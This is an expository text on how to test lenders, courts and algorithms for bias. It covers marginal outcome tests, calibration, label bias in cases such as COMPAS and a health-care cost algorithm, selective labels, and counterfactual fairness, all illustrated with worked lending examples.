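Lenders rarely learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, but when a scientific conference publishes its rejections, researchers can follow both accepted and rejected papers. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) studied 10,416 papers whose review scores left the decision open at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Organisers called area chairs decided which to accept. At the same review scores, papers without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often.

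If area chairs had held these papers to a higher bar, both the accepted and the rejected ones should have done better afterwards than other papers with the same decision. The researchers measured later success by citations, novelty and, for rejected papers, where they eventually appeared. They also looked for gaps by country and gender. Across their 27 comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference in the direction a higher bar would produce.

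Ibrahim and colleagues say this is "not an exoneration". ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, but many authors post their papers online before the decision. The acceptance gap was 3.4 points for papers whose authors were identifiable this way and only 0.2 points for the rest. Area chairs may have been using an author's institution as evidence of quality, which anonymous review is supposed to prevent. If that evidence was accurate, an outcome test could not detect the practice, because the least promising papers accepted from each group would have been equally good.

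### Comparing the last people accepted

A more direct fix is to compare only the marginal people from each group. Suppose a bank assigns applicants to loan officers at random. Of every 100 applicants from group 0, a strict officer approves 60, of whom 54 repay, and a lenient officer approves 70, of whom 61 repay. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the extra 10 people are the marginal ones. Of these, 7 repay, a rate of 70%, compared with 90% for everyone the strict officer approves and 87% for everyone the lenient officer approves. The checker does the same for group 1 and compares the two marginal rates.

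This method needs three assumptions: assignment to officers is as good as random, the choice of officer affects repayment only through the approval decision, and lenient officers approve everyone strict officers would approve. *Leniency Designs* (2025) notes that the usual statistical checks test these assumptions jointly, so a failed check does not show which one is wrong.

Canay and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the marginal rates might not reveal bias even if the checker knew them exactly. Suppose a lender accepts a lower chance of repayment from long-standing customers because they bring in other business. The bar, the minimum chance it accepts, starts at 90% and falls by 2 points a year for everyone. A new customer has a 75% chance of repaying in group 1 and a 69% chance in group 0, and both rise by 1 point a year. Members of group 1 reach the bar after 5 years, when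 it is 80%, and members of group 0 reach it after 7 years, when it is 76%. The marginal test indicates that group 1 faces a higher bar, although the lender applies the same bar to any two people who have been customers for equally long.

Canay and colleagues prove that when the bar can vary with features the checker doesn't see, the marginal gap can be positive, negative or zero, whether the decision-maker is unbiased or biased against either group. This can happen even if those features are unrelated to group membership. The test is valid if each decision-maker's bar for each group varies only with features the checker can see. The marginal gap then equals the difference between the two groups' bars, but it can't show whether that difference comes from prejudice, mistaken predictions or some other aim.

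Hull (2021) defends the test in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* by defining bias differently. Hull calls a decision-maker unbiased if their decisions could have come from accurately predicting the outcome they are supposed to care about, using race and some other information, and applying the same cutoff to everyone. A marginal gap always rules this out. In the example, the lender could raise the chance of repayment from 76% to 80% by replacing a borderline customer from group 0 with one from group 1, so it isn't simply choosing the safest borrowers.

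Hull also objects that Canay and colleagues' definition depends on specifying what the decision-maker knew. Suppose a judge overlooks part of a defendant's file but makes accurate predictions from the rest. Measured against the whole file, the judge's standard seems to vary from person to person, and Canay and colleagues would call the marginal test uninformative. The judge passes under Hull's definition, which seems reasonable because the judge has accurate beliefs and applies one standard to everyone.

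Both sides agree on the mathematics, so the choice of reading depends on what the decision-maker may consider. If repayment is the lender's only legitimate aim, a marginal gap is evidence that something is wrong. If the lender may also value loyal customers, the checker has to compare people with similar histories before treating a gap as evidence.

On either reading, a lender can pass while using A. If it treats group membership as accurate evidence about repayment and applies one bar to the resulting predictions, there is no marginal gap. Hull describes a study by Feigenberg and Miller in which Texas state troopers passed the marginal test although they searched minority drivers more often. Among drivers with similar recorded features, the typical trooper seemed to search at random, but at a higher rate for minorities. Hull suggests looking at how the success rate changes as a decision-maker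 becomes more lenient. If a loan officer ranks applicants accurately, each additional applicant they approve should be less likely to repay than the last. If the success rate stays flat, as it would with random searches, the decision-maker isn't ranking people by risk.

### When the bar is in the code

If an algorithm approves everyone with a score of at least 80%, a checker with access to it can simply read off the bar. The question is then whether 80% means the same risk in each group. *Calibration within groups* requires

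P(Y = repaid | score = s, A = 1) = P(Y = repaid | score = s, A = 0), for every score s

This is predictive invariance applied to the model's output. A stricter version also requires both sides to equal s. Hull shows that when an algorithm uses a fixed cutoff, the marginal outcome test measures the calibration gap at that cutoff.

Suppose 80% of group 1 and 86% of group 0 repay among applicants with a score of 80%. A lender that sets the cutoff at 80% for everyone then requires a better chance of repayment from group 0. Gaebler and Goel count this as a double standard, even if it is unintentional. It could happen if income predicts repayment differently in the two groups and the model does not account for this.

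If the invented lender applies a cutoff to an unbiased but noisy score, group 1 applicants at the cutoff repay more than group 0 applicants at the cutoff. The gap is the same 0.1 that made this score fail Cleary's test. The lender could close it by adding A to the model, which the law may forbid, or reduce it by finding a less noisy score.

Knowing the cutoff doesn't make average success rates any more informative. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018) lists *precision*, the success rate among accepted people, as one of the measures that people try to equalize between groups. Requiring equal precision amounts to applying Becker's test, so it has the same problem of infra-marginality. Error rates also depend on how risk is distributed in each group, as the work on selection invariance showed. An unsuccessful bill in Idaho would have required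 algorithms that assess defendants before trial to have equal error rates across groups.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a calibrated model can generally equalize only one kind of error across groups, such as the rate at which it rejects people who would have succeeded. Doing so is no better than randomly replacing some of an existing model's predictions.

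### Leaving out what would help

Calibration itself is easy to satisfy with a crude model. An earlier version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calls it only a weak guarantee of equity and compares the problem to redlining. Suppose that everyone with a high income has a 95% chance of repaying and everyone with a low income has a 55% chance. Half of group 0 and three-quarters of group 1 have high incomes, and the two groups live in different postcodes. The lender's cutoff is 80%:

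| Model uses | Scores in group 0 | Group 0 approved | Scores in group 1 | Group 1 approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 95% or 55% | 50% | 95% or 55% | 75% |
| Postcode only | 75% | None | 85% | All |

Both models are calibrated, because people with a given score repay at that rate. Both apply the same cutoff to everyone, and neither takes A as an input. But the second model refuses every safe borrower in group 0 and approves every risky one in group 1. A lender could leave out income to get this result. Comparing approval rates among people with the same true chance of repaying, as in risk-adjusted regression, would reveal the gap if the checker's own estimates include income.

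Gaebler and Goel suggest that a failure of their condition on risk distributions may be a warning sign, since a decision-maker could cause this failure by ignoring informative features to hide discrimination. The checker can look for this by training a second model with the features the lender left out. If the second model separates safe from risky applicants much better within group 0, the lender should explain why it didn't use those features. But the lender in the second row has never lent to anyone in group 0, so it has no repayment records from that group to train or test the second model on.

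## When the recorded outcome is biased or missing

A lender that has lent to both groups has repayment records for both, but those records can be wrong. Suppose the invented lender applies the same approval threshold to everyone and approves 1,000 people from each group, 100 of whom never repay. Its staff check group 0's accounts every week and log any late payment as a default. They check group 1's accounts once a quarter, by which time borrowers who were only late have caught up. The records therefore show a default rate of 15% for group 0 and 10% for group 1, although the true rate is 10% for both.

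The outcome test would suggest that the lender held group 0 to a lower standard. The same error can also hide discrimination. If the lender had held group 0 to a higher standard, so that only 5% of that group's borrowers actually defaulted, the five extra percentage points would raise the recorded rate to 10% and the test would show no difference.

The lender now trains a model on these records. Suppose that the groups are the same size and live in different postcodes, that nothing else predicts default, and that the lender refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 13%:

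| Model uses postcode | Estimated risk, group 0 | Estimated risk, group 1 | Calibration check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 15% | 10% | Passes | Refuses all of group 0 |
| No | 12.5% | 12.5% | Fails | Approves everyone |

The first model passes because its estimates match the records in each group. The second treats equally risky people alike, but it fails because group 0 has more recorded defaults at the same score.

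Cleary's test and risk-adjusted regression have the same weakness, because any comparison of recorded outcomes measures

recorded gap = true gap + gap in recording errors

and the records give only the total. Computer scientists call the outcome that a model learns to predict its *label*, and systematic errors in it *label bias*. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calls this "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". Errors in features are easier to handle if the outcomes are right, because a model that includes A can learn what a given feature value means in each group. If the outcomes are biased, including A teaches the model the bias.

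### How few wrong records it takes

Small errors in the recorded outcome can change the conclusion of a fairness check. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) studied COMPAS, a tool used in American courts, with rearrest as the recorded outcome. They assumed that some white defendants had reoffended without being caught and, for simplicity, that Black defendants' records were complete.

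COMPAS passed a calibration test by race (p = 0.49). In the worst case, it would fail if 20 white reoffenders, all with a score of 8 out of 10, had escaped arrest. If at most a tenth of the white reoffenders at any score could have escaped arrest, it would take 30. A tool that the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing data failed the test, apparently because it overestimated white offenders' risk, but it would pass if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest in the right pattern.

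Fogliato and colleagues found that if both racial groups truly reoffended equally often, the gaps in COMPAS's error rates would be larger than the recorded gaps under most patterns of hidden reoffending. This counts against the argument, made by some defenders of COMPAS, that its error rates differ by race only because rearrest rates do.

### Predicting costs instead of illness

The best-known case of label bias is in American health care, where commercial algorithms choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used. They had its inputs and scores, and data on later health, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. Patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically.

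The algorithm did not use race. It predicted patients' medical costs for the next year about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

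The two results are consistent because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and discrimination.

To see how much this mattered, the researchers swapped healthier white patients just above the cutoff for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swap relied on patients' actual later illnesses, which no model knows in advance. The researchers therefore also trained new models, all without race, and looked at the patients whom each one placed above the 97th percentile:

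| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. The manufacturer and the researchers then worked together to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84%.

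A count of diagnoses can also be incomplete, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. The Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, so the count may still understate their needs.

### Combining several flawed measures of health

Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes*, tried to avoid relying on any single record. Using data released by Obermeyer and colleagues, they applied a factor model that treated the outcome, true health, as an unobserved variable underlying eight measurements: two kinds of cost, the number of chronic conditions and five clinical readings, such as blood pressure. They then predicted this variable from the previous year's records.

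They compared three risk scores by how many fewer chronic conditions white patients had than Black patients with the same score:

| Risk score | White patients' conditions relative to Black patients' |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the commercial score | 0.96 fewer |
| Predicted cost, treating everyone as Black when scoring | 0.58 fewer |
| Predicted underlying health | 0.05 fewer |

The last difference was not statistically significant, so the unfairness that Obermeyer and colleagues had found almost disappeared. But the model assumes measurement invariance, meaning that equally healthy Black and white patients have the same expected value on all eight measurements. Boeschoten and colleagues tested this and found that white patients' costs were about 22% higher at the same level of health. Tested in turn, the other seven measurements also showed statistically significant differences, although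 some of these differences were small. Each test used the remaining measurements as anchors, so the tests can't establish which measurements are biased.

The researchers report that the scores could be made fairer without allowing for such differences. However, they judged fairness by the number of chronic conditions, which was one of the eight measurements and itself showed a strong difference. The near-zero gap therefore shows that the score agrees with diagnosed conditions, but not necessarily with true health. Kraus and Kern, who left costs out of their measure of health, eliminated the racial gap between people with the same predicted risk on only three of six measurements.

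### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that giving a model more information can make it worse when the label is biased, although modellers usually assume that more information can only help.

Suppose a lender's strict branches record every missed payment and its lax branches record half. The same mix of borrowers uses both, and they miss one payment a year on average. Two borrowers, one at each kind of branch, both have one missed payment on record from last year. The borrower at the lax branch has probably missed more than one:

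| Branch | Missed payments expected next year | Missed payments the branch will record |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lax | 1.33 | 0.67 |

(These figures assume that borrowers miss payments at random and that their underlying rates follow an exponential distribution.)

A model trained on the records with the branch as an input will predict 1.00 and 0.67, so it will rank the riskier borrower as safer. Without the branch, and if the branches are equally busy, it will predict about 0.84 for both. Both predictions are too low, but the average squared error is smaller. If the strict branches mainly serve group 0, leaving out the branch also stops the model from penalising that group for being monitored more closely.

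Leaving out a feature Z improves predictions of the true outcome Y if, among people with the same other features X, Z is correlated with Y in one direction and with the recorded outcome Y′ in the other. This rule requires the prediction to be linear in Z, which is always true when Z has only two values. If the recording errors are random noise unrelated to any feature, including extra features doesn't worsen predictions in this way.

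The lender can measure the correlation with the recorded outcome, Y′, but usually not with the true outcome, Y, so it needs a theory of how the records arose or accurate outcomes for some people. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used data on 25,918 felony arrests and had to simulate the true offences. Whether knowing the neighbourhood helped depended on their assumptions about its link to crime.

The health data contain a more direct measure of need, the number of chronic diseases a patient later has. The researchers trained two models to predict costs, one with all 150 available features and the other with only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs, race, sex and age. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases and enrolled more Black patients.

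A model also inherits more label bias when its features reveal A. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, took 1,112 applications to a master's programme and treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth. They then raised men's scores by b points on average, lowered women's by b, and trained models on the altered scores. If switching an application's gender cues raises the estimated chance that the applicant is a man by π, then

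bias the model inherits = 2b × π

Their models took numerical summaries of the application text as input, but not gender. The summaries revealed gender almost perfectly, with π = 0.91, so the models inherited about nine-tenths of the bias. To reduce the bias, the researchers had a language model score each application on hundreds of items that experts consider relevant, such as coursework, and used only those scores. This reduced the gap between men and women and selected stronger applicants, judged by measures such as the original scores.

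### Checking the labels

Some recent audits look for label bias when the true outcomes are unknown. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) looks for groups in which a model's predictions often differ from the labels people gave to images. The method works when the bias is moderate, but it becomes less sensitive when the model learns the systematic errors. In the lending example, a model that uses postcode would predict the biased default rates, so the method would not detect the bias.

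An audit can also fail to distinguish bad labels from a bad model. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit tool for clinical risk models, requires the user to name the features that might be proxies for A. In 48 test runs where the model was at fault, the tool was given unrelated features. It reported no material disparity in 36 runs and attributed the problem to the labels in the other 12.

The most reliable check is to establish the truth for a small random sample. If the lender's checker reread the payment histories behind some recorded defaults, about a third of the defaults in group 0 would turn out to be late payments, and none in group 1 would. The checker should also sample borrowers with clean records, since the lender may have missed some defaults. Labelling can be slow. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) reports that, in medicine, labelling one discharge summary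 can take ten minutes and require several clinicians. It proposes combining a few carefully labelled cases with many unlabelled ones to get more precise estimates.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, which computer scientists call the *selective labels* problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls comparing groups only among accepted people a "naive approach".

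Suppose that, at a certain income, 80 of every 100 applicants in each group would repay. The lender approves everyone in group 1, and 80% repay. It interviews group 0 and approves only the 50 of every 100 who seem safest, and 48 of those (96%) repay. A checker who assumed that refused applicants were like approved ones would find a 16-point difference in risk that doesn't exist. If the lender had picked the 50 at random, about 80% would have repaid in both groups. The outcome test would then find no difference, although half of the group 0 applicants who would have repaid got no loan.

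Without further assumptions, the checker can still work out a range for the share of a group that would repay. It is at least the share who got a loan and repaid, and at most that share plus the share who were refused. In the earlier example with randomly assigned loan officers, the strict officer approved 60 of every 100 applicants from group 0, and 54 repaid, so between 54% and 94% of the group would repay. The lenient officer approved 70, and 61 repaid, which gives a range of 61% to 91%. Because the assignment was random, both ranges apply to the same population, and the checker can use the narrower one.

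The lender can replace the range with an estimate by approving some refused applicants at random. Suppose the strict officer has refused 4,000 of 10,000 applicants, and the lender gives loans to 200 of those refused, chosen at random. If 140 repay, the lender takes losses on the other 60. It can then estimate that about 70% of the refused applicants would have repaid, so the estimated repayment rate for the whole group is 54% + 0.4 × 70% = 82%, give or take about 2.5 points.

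If the lender won't make random loans, the checker can estimate what share of the group would repay by extrapolating from lenient officers to an imaginary one who approves everyone. The estimate depends on how the trend is assumed to continue. It is 82% if every 10 extra approvals keep adding 7 good borrowers, and about 79% if the repayment rate keeps falling in a straight line as approvals rise.

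In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used this method on New York City bail decisions from 2008 to 2013. Courts assigned judges more or less at random, and some judges released 85% of defendants or more, so the extrapolation was fairly short. The researchers first trained a conventional risk model on released defendants only, without race. It scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested if released. Correcting for the missing outcomes cut the model's mean squared error by about 12.5% but barely changed the racial gap, which came from differences in inputs such as past convictions. Removing those differences closed the gap with little loss of accuracy. In an earlier paper, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020), the same economists found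 that a more sophisticated algorithm would recommend release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

Random assignment makes it possible to estimate missing outcomes but doesn't correct biased ones. If police are quicker to arrest Black defendants, the estimates for a hypothetical judge who releases everyone will include that bias. Arnold and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on policing.

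Sometimes a checker can reach a conclusion without knowing the missing outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives conditions for showing that a lender's algorithm could be improved. When the test succeeds, it produces an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and does not widen the gap in approval rates, whatever the refused applicants would have done. This could help a plaintiff who must propose a less discriminatory policy.

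Police records also leave out everyone officers did not stop. Suppose Black and white pedestrians behave the same way, but officers stop 300 of every 1,000 Black pedestrians and 100 of every 1,000 white pedestrians, then search half of those stopped in each group. The search rate in the records is 50% for both groups, but officers have searched 150 of every 1,000 Black pedestrians and 50 of every 1,000 white pedestrians.

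*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) considers the same problem for prosecutors, who decide whether to charge people whose arrests may have been discriminatory. Some researchers object that studying only arrested people builds the earlier discrimination into the data. The paper argues that a checker can still measure discrimination in the charging decision itself by comparing groups of cases that would have had the same charging outcomes if prosecutors had perceived everyone's race the same way. Even if this comparison finds no discrimination in charging, the police may still have discriminated in making the arrests.

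## Asking what would have happened to the same person in another group

The tests so far compare different people, such as two applicants from different groups with the same score. But an applicant who suspects that a lender refused her because of her group wants to know whether she would have got the loan if she had been in the other group. Nobody can observe this, so a checker has to infer it from assumptions about how group membership affects the rest of her file.

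Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned the applicant's question into a definition. A decision is counterfactually fair if, for applicants with any features x in any group a, and for any other group a′,

P(D(a) = approve | X = x, A = a) = P(D(a′) = approve | X = x, A = a)

Here D(a′) is the decision these applicants would have received in group a′. Both sides of the equation describe the same people, with their actual features and group.

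### Inferring, changing and recomputing

The calculation needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each feature arises from other features and from background factors. Background factors are facts about a person that nothing else in the model affects. For the invented lender's score, the equations are

Q = μ·A + u

S = Q + δ·A + e

and the background factors are u and e. Suppose that group 1 scores 0.5 points higher on average, that A causes the whole gap, and that an applicant from group 0 has a recorded score of 0.3. The calculation has three steps:

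1. Infer her background factors from her file. She is in group 0, so A is zero and u + e = 0.3.
2. Change A from 0 to 1, and leave u and e alone.
3. Recompute everything downstream of A. Her score becomes 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.5, it refuses her, but it would have approved her in group 1. Its decision is not counterfactually fair, even though it never looked at her group. (When a file doesn't determine what the later steps need to know about the background factors, step 1 gives a range of possible values with probabilities, and the calculation averages over them.)

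The lender could pass the counterfactual test by requiring a score of 0.5 from group 0 and 1.0 from group 1. But it would be using A openly, and it would fail a test of conditional parity, because members of group 0 would be more likely to get a loan than members of group 1 with the same score. Kusner and colleagues explain that the two kinds of test conflict because, if A raises scores, two people from different groups with the same score must have different background factors. Comparing them is therefore not the same as comparing one person with herself in the other group.

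Ignoring A can even create unfairness where there was none. In an example from the same paper, an insurer can see whether drivers prefer red cars. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose that

preference for red = A + U

accident cost = U

where U is aggressiveness, with a variance of 0.75, and half of the drivers have A = 1. An insurer that fits costs to car preference alone gives it a weight of 0.75, so it charges drivers with A = 1 an extra 0.75 compared with equally aggressive drivers from the other group. If the insurer includes A in the fit, the prediction becomes preference − A, which is exactly U, so the price no longer depends on race.

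The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only features that A doesn't affect, but there may be hardly any. Kusner and colleagues had this problem when they used data on 21,790 students at 163 American law schools to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They believed that race and sex affected all three, so they built two models. One inferred a hidden quality, "knowledge", that influences all three but is independent of race and sex. The other subtracted the average effects of race and sex from the grades and exam scores and used what was left.

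| What the prediction uses | Typical error in predicted grades |
|---|---|
| Everything, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Everything except race and sex | 0.894 |
| Scores after subtracting the effects of race and sex | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models were slightly less accurate, but only at predicting grades that the researchers considered biased. To check the first two models for fairness, the researchers used their own "knowledge" model to simulate each student's results under a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions, but changing sex made little difference because sex had only a weak effect on the scores. These findings depend on the causal model being right.

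### Permitting some of the effects

Full counterfactual fairness makes the lender responsible for every consequence of group membership, even those the lender did not cause. For example, Bhadane and colleagues prove that in the case of Berkeley's admissions, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if there are no hidden factors. The university would therefore fail the test simply because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

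*Path-specific* fairness allows A to affect the decision through some routes but not others. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a college where race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect both their preparation and their admissions test scores. The college might allow differences that come from preparation but not from access to test coaching. To check this, we change race only along the route from opportunities to test score to decision, and keep each applicant's preparation the same.

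For the lender, the natural effect to permit is the one through true qualification. We then leave Q alone and change A only in the equation for S, so the applicant's score rises by δ:

| Effects permitted | True gap (μ) | Measurement bias (δ) | Score to compare with 0.3 | Decision at a cutoff of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any split adding up to 0.5 | | 0.8 | Approve |
| Through qualification | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | Refuse |
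| Through qualification | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.55 | Approve |

The lender has treated this applicant fairly in the second row but not in the third. Both rows imply the same average gap in recorded scores, so the checker can't tell from the scores alone which row applies and again needs outside information.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) prove a more general result in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. Knowing the full joint distribution of the attribute A, the features and the outcomes is not always enough to tell whether a prediction depends on A through an unacceptable route, because different causal models can produce identical data.

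They also offer a simpler way to specify which paths are acceptable, by labelling features instead of judging every path. A *resolving variable* is one that A influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory, such as the choice of department at Berkeley. A *proxy* is a feature that A affects and that we think should not influence the decision, which is a narrower definition than any feature associated with A.

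The two labels lead to different default rules. A sceptic objects to every route from A to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable. Someone with what Kilbertus and colleagues call the "benevolent viewpoint" accepts every route unless it passes through a proxy. Suppose we label the lender's income feature as resolving and the loyalty card as a proxy, but can't agree on how to label postcode, which A also affects. The sceptic would forbid the lender to use postcode, while someone with the benevolent viewpoint would allow it.

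Deleting a proxy from the inputs isn't always enough. Suppose card M also gives its holders discounts, which add 0.2 to their savings, and the lender scores applicants by

savings + w × (1 for card M, 0 for card W)

If we gave someone card M instead of card W, their score would change by 0.2 + w. Dropping the card sets w to zero, which leaves a difference of 0.2. To remove the card's whole influence, the lender has to keep it as an input and set w to −0.2. If the card affected nothing else in the file, dropping the card would be enough.

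### Average effects that cancel

When individual counterfactuals are out of reach, a checker can estimate average effects along each route. The first loan table, with its two income levels, shows how. Suppose that sex affects income, that both may affect approval, and that no hidden factors confuse these relationships. The checker combines one group's approval rates at each income with the other group's incomes:

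| Approval rates | Incomes | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Men's | Men's | 50% |
| Men's | Women's | 65% |
| Women's | Women's | 50% |

Applicants with women's incomes would get a loan 65% of the time if treated as men and 50% of the time if treated as women. The direct effect of being a man is therefore +15 percentage points. Men's lower incomes reduce their chance of getting a loan by 15 points, so the total effect of sex is zero. *PopResume* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation to evaluate AI models that screen résumés.

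Kusner and colleagues warn that a total effect of zero does not guarantee fairness, since a lender could still discriminate strongly against half of its applicants and in favour of the other half.

### Which group test matches

Because nobody can observe counterfactuals, it would help to have an ordinary statistical test that gives the same verdict. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that such a test exists in some cases, and that the right one depends on how bias got into the data:

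| Source of the bias | Example | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error: group affects how people record the outcome | Police catch one group's offenders more often | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the outcome: group and outcome affect who is in the data | Wealthier people and sick people are likelier to have lab tests | Equalized odds |
| Selection on features: group and features affect who is in the data | People choose a bank based partly on their finances and group | Calibration |

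*Equalized odds* means that people with the same outcome are equally likely to be approved whatever their group, so sensitivity and specificity are each the same across groups.

The selection results follow because, in this setting, a counterfactually fair model relies only on the part of the features that A doesn't affect. If people enter the data because of their outcome and group, that part is independent of A given the outcome, so the model satisfies equalized odds. If they enter because of their features and group, A adds no information about the outcome given that part, so the model is calibrated.

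Staff at the lender logged group 0's late payments as defaults, which is measurement error. The lender's postcode model passed a calibration check while refusing everyone in group 0. Demographic parity is the test that matches this kind of error, and the model fails it.

Anthis and Veitch checked their results on American census records, to which they added a simulated protected attribute and each kind of bias in turn. On the test that matched the bias, the counterfactually fair model's gap between groups was never more than 0.004. On the other tests, the gaps ranged from about 0.08 to 0.82, so a checker who used the wrong test would have judged a fair model unfair. In the experiment with measurement error, the fair model agreed with the biased records less often than a standard model did (77% against 83%) but with the correct records more often (82% against 80%), so fairness need not reduce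 accuracy.

These equivalences need the strong assumptions that nothing causes both A and the other variables, and that the link between A and the outcome is "purely spurious". The second assumption requires that, once we know someone's group, only features that A doesn't affect give useful information about the outcome. The invented lender doesn't meet this condition, because A affects the score and the score predicts repayment.

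The same condition limits Pope and Sydnor's method for handling proxies, which averages out A. Anthis and Veitch prove that this method gives a counterfactually fair model when the link is purely spurious. In the red-car example the link is not purely spurious, and the method fails. The full prediction is preference − A, and averaging over two equal groups gives preference − 0.5. Changing a driver's race would change their preference for red cars by 1, which would change their price by the same amount.

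### Is it just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the causal definition adds little to demographic parity. They note that a counterfactually fair decision depends only on background factors. If those factors have the same distribution in both groups, approval rates must be equal, which is demographic parity.

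The proof of the converse starts with any model that satisfies demographic parity and defines the person's background factor as that model's output. It then adds a causal model in which the forbidden attribute A doesn't affect this factor. Changing A therefore doesn't change the output, so the original model meets the definition of counterfactual fairness.

Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original definition of counterfactual fairness, accepts in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that it implies demographic parity in the simplest case, where the forbidden attribute A shares no hidden causes with the features and every effect of A counts as unfair. But Silva rejects the claim that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness, because a number does not become a background factor just by being called one.

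Silva's counterexample works for the lender too. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 in each group, with averages of 0 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.2 above their own group's average. It approves 42% of each group, so demographic parity holds, and the applicant with a score of 0.3 gets a loan. Would she have got one in group 1? That depends on the correlation between the scores people have in one group and the scores the same people would have had in the other:

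- If the correlation is 1, everyone moves up by 0.5. She scores 0.8, which is still 0.3 above average, and gets the loan.
- If the correlation is 0.6 and scores follow bell curves, her expected score is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.8. She needs 0.7, so her chance of getting the loan is about 49%.

No experiment can measure this correlation, because each person has only one of the two scores. Demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness only if we add an assumption, such as that changing group would shift everyone's score by the same amount.

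Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a model with demographic parity can fail the counterfactual test when the causal model is fixed in advance, and say that their result covers the case where they can choose the causal model. So the disagreement is mostly about whether that choice should be free. It shouldn't be when checking a lender, because a lender that could invent a causal model to suit its decisions would pass whenever its approval rates were equal across groups.

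The two papers also disagree about the evidence. Rosenblatt and Witter found that two simple methods for achieving demographic parity did better than three algorithms from the original paper on fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva replies that their version of one algorithm just drops the protected attributes, the approach counterfactual fairness was meant to replace.

Equal approval rates are also no longer good evidence that a model is counterfactually fair if the lender has adjusted the model until the rates match. In linking the two tests, Anthis and Veitch assume that causal effects never cancel exactly by coincidence, but Kilbertus and colleagues point out that exact cancellation arises naturally when people design predictors.

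Unequal rates don't always prove unfairness either. Suppose one group is older than the other, but group membership didn't cause the age difference. A lender that judged applicants only by age would be counterfactually fair but still approve the groups at different rates.

### What causal rules do to decisions

To study what happens when an institution adopts these definitions as rules, Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated a college with 100,000 applicants. One racial group had fewer educational opportunities and therefore lower preparation and test scores. They found the admissions policy that people who value both graduation and diversity would prefer under each of several causal definitions.

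In every case, a policy not bound by the causal rule would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class. The best policy under counterfactual fairness, and under path-specific fairness for the route through test scores, was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance, regardless of test score or race.

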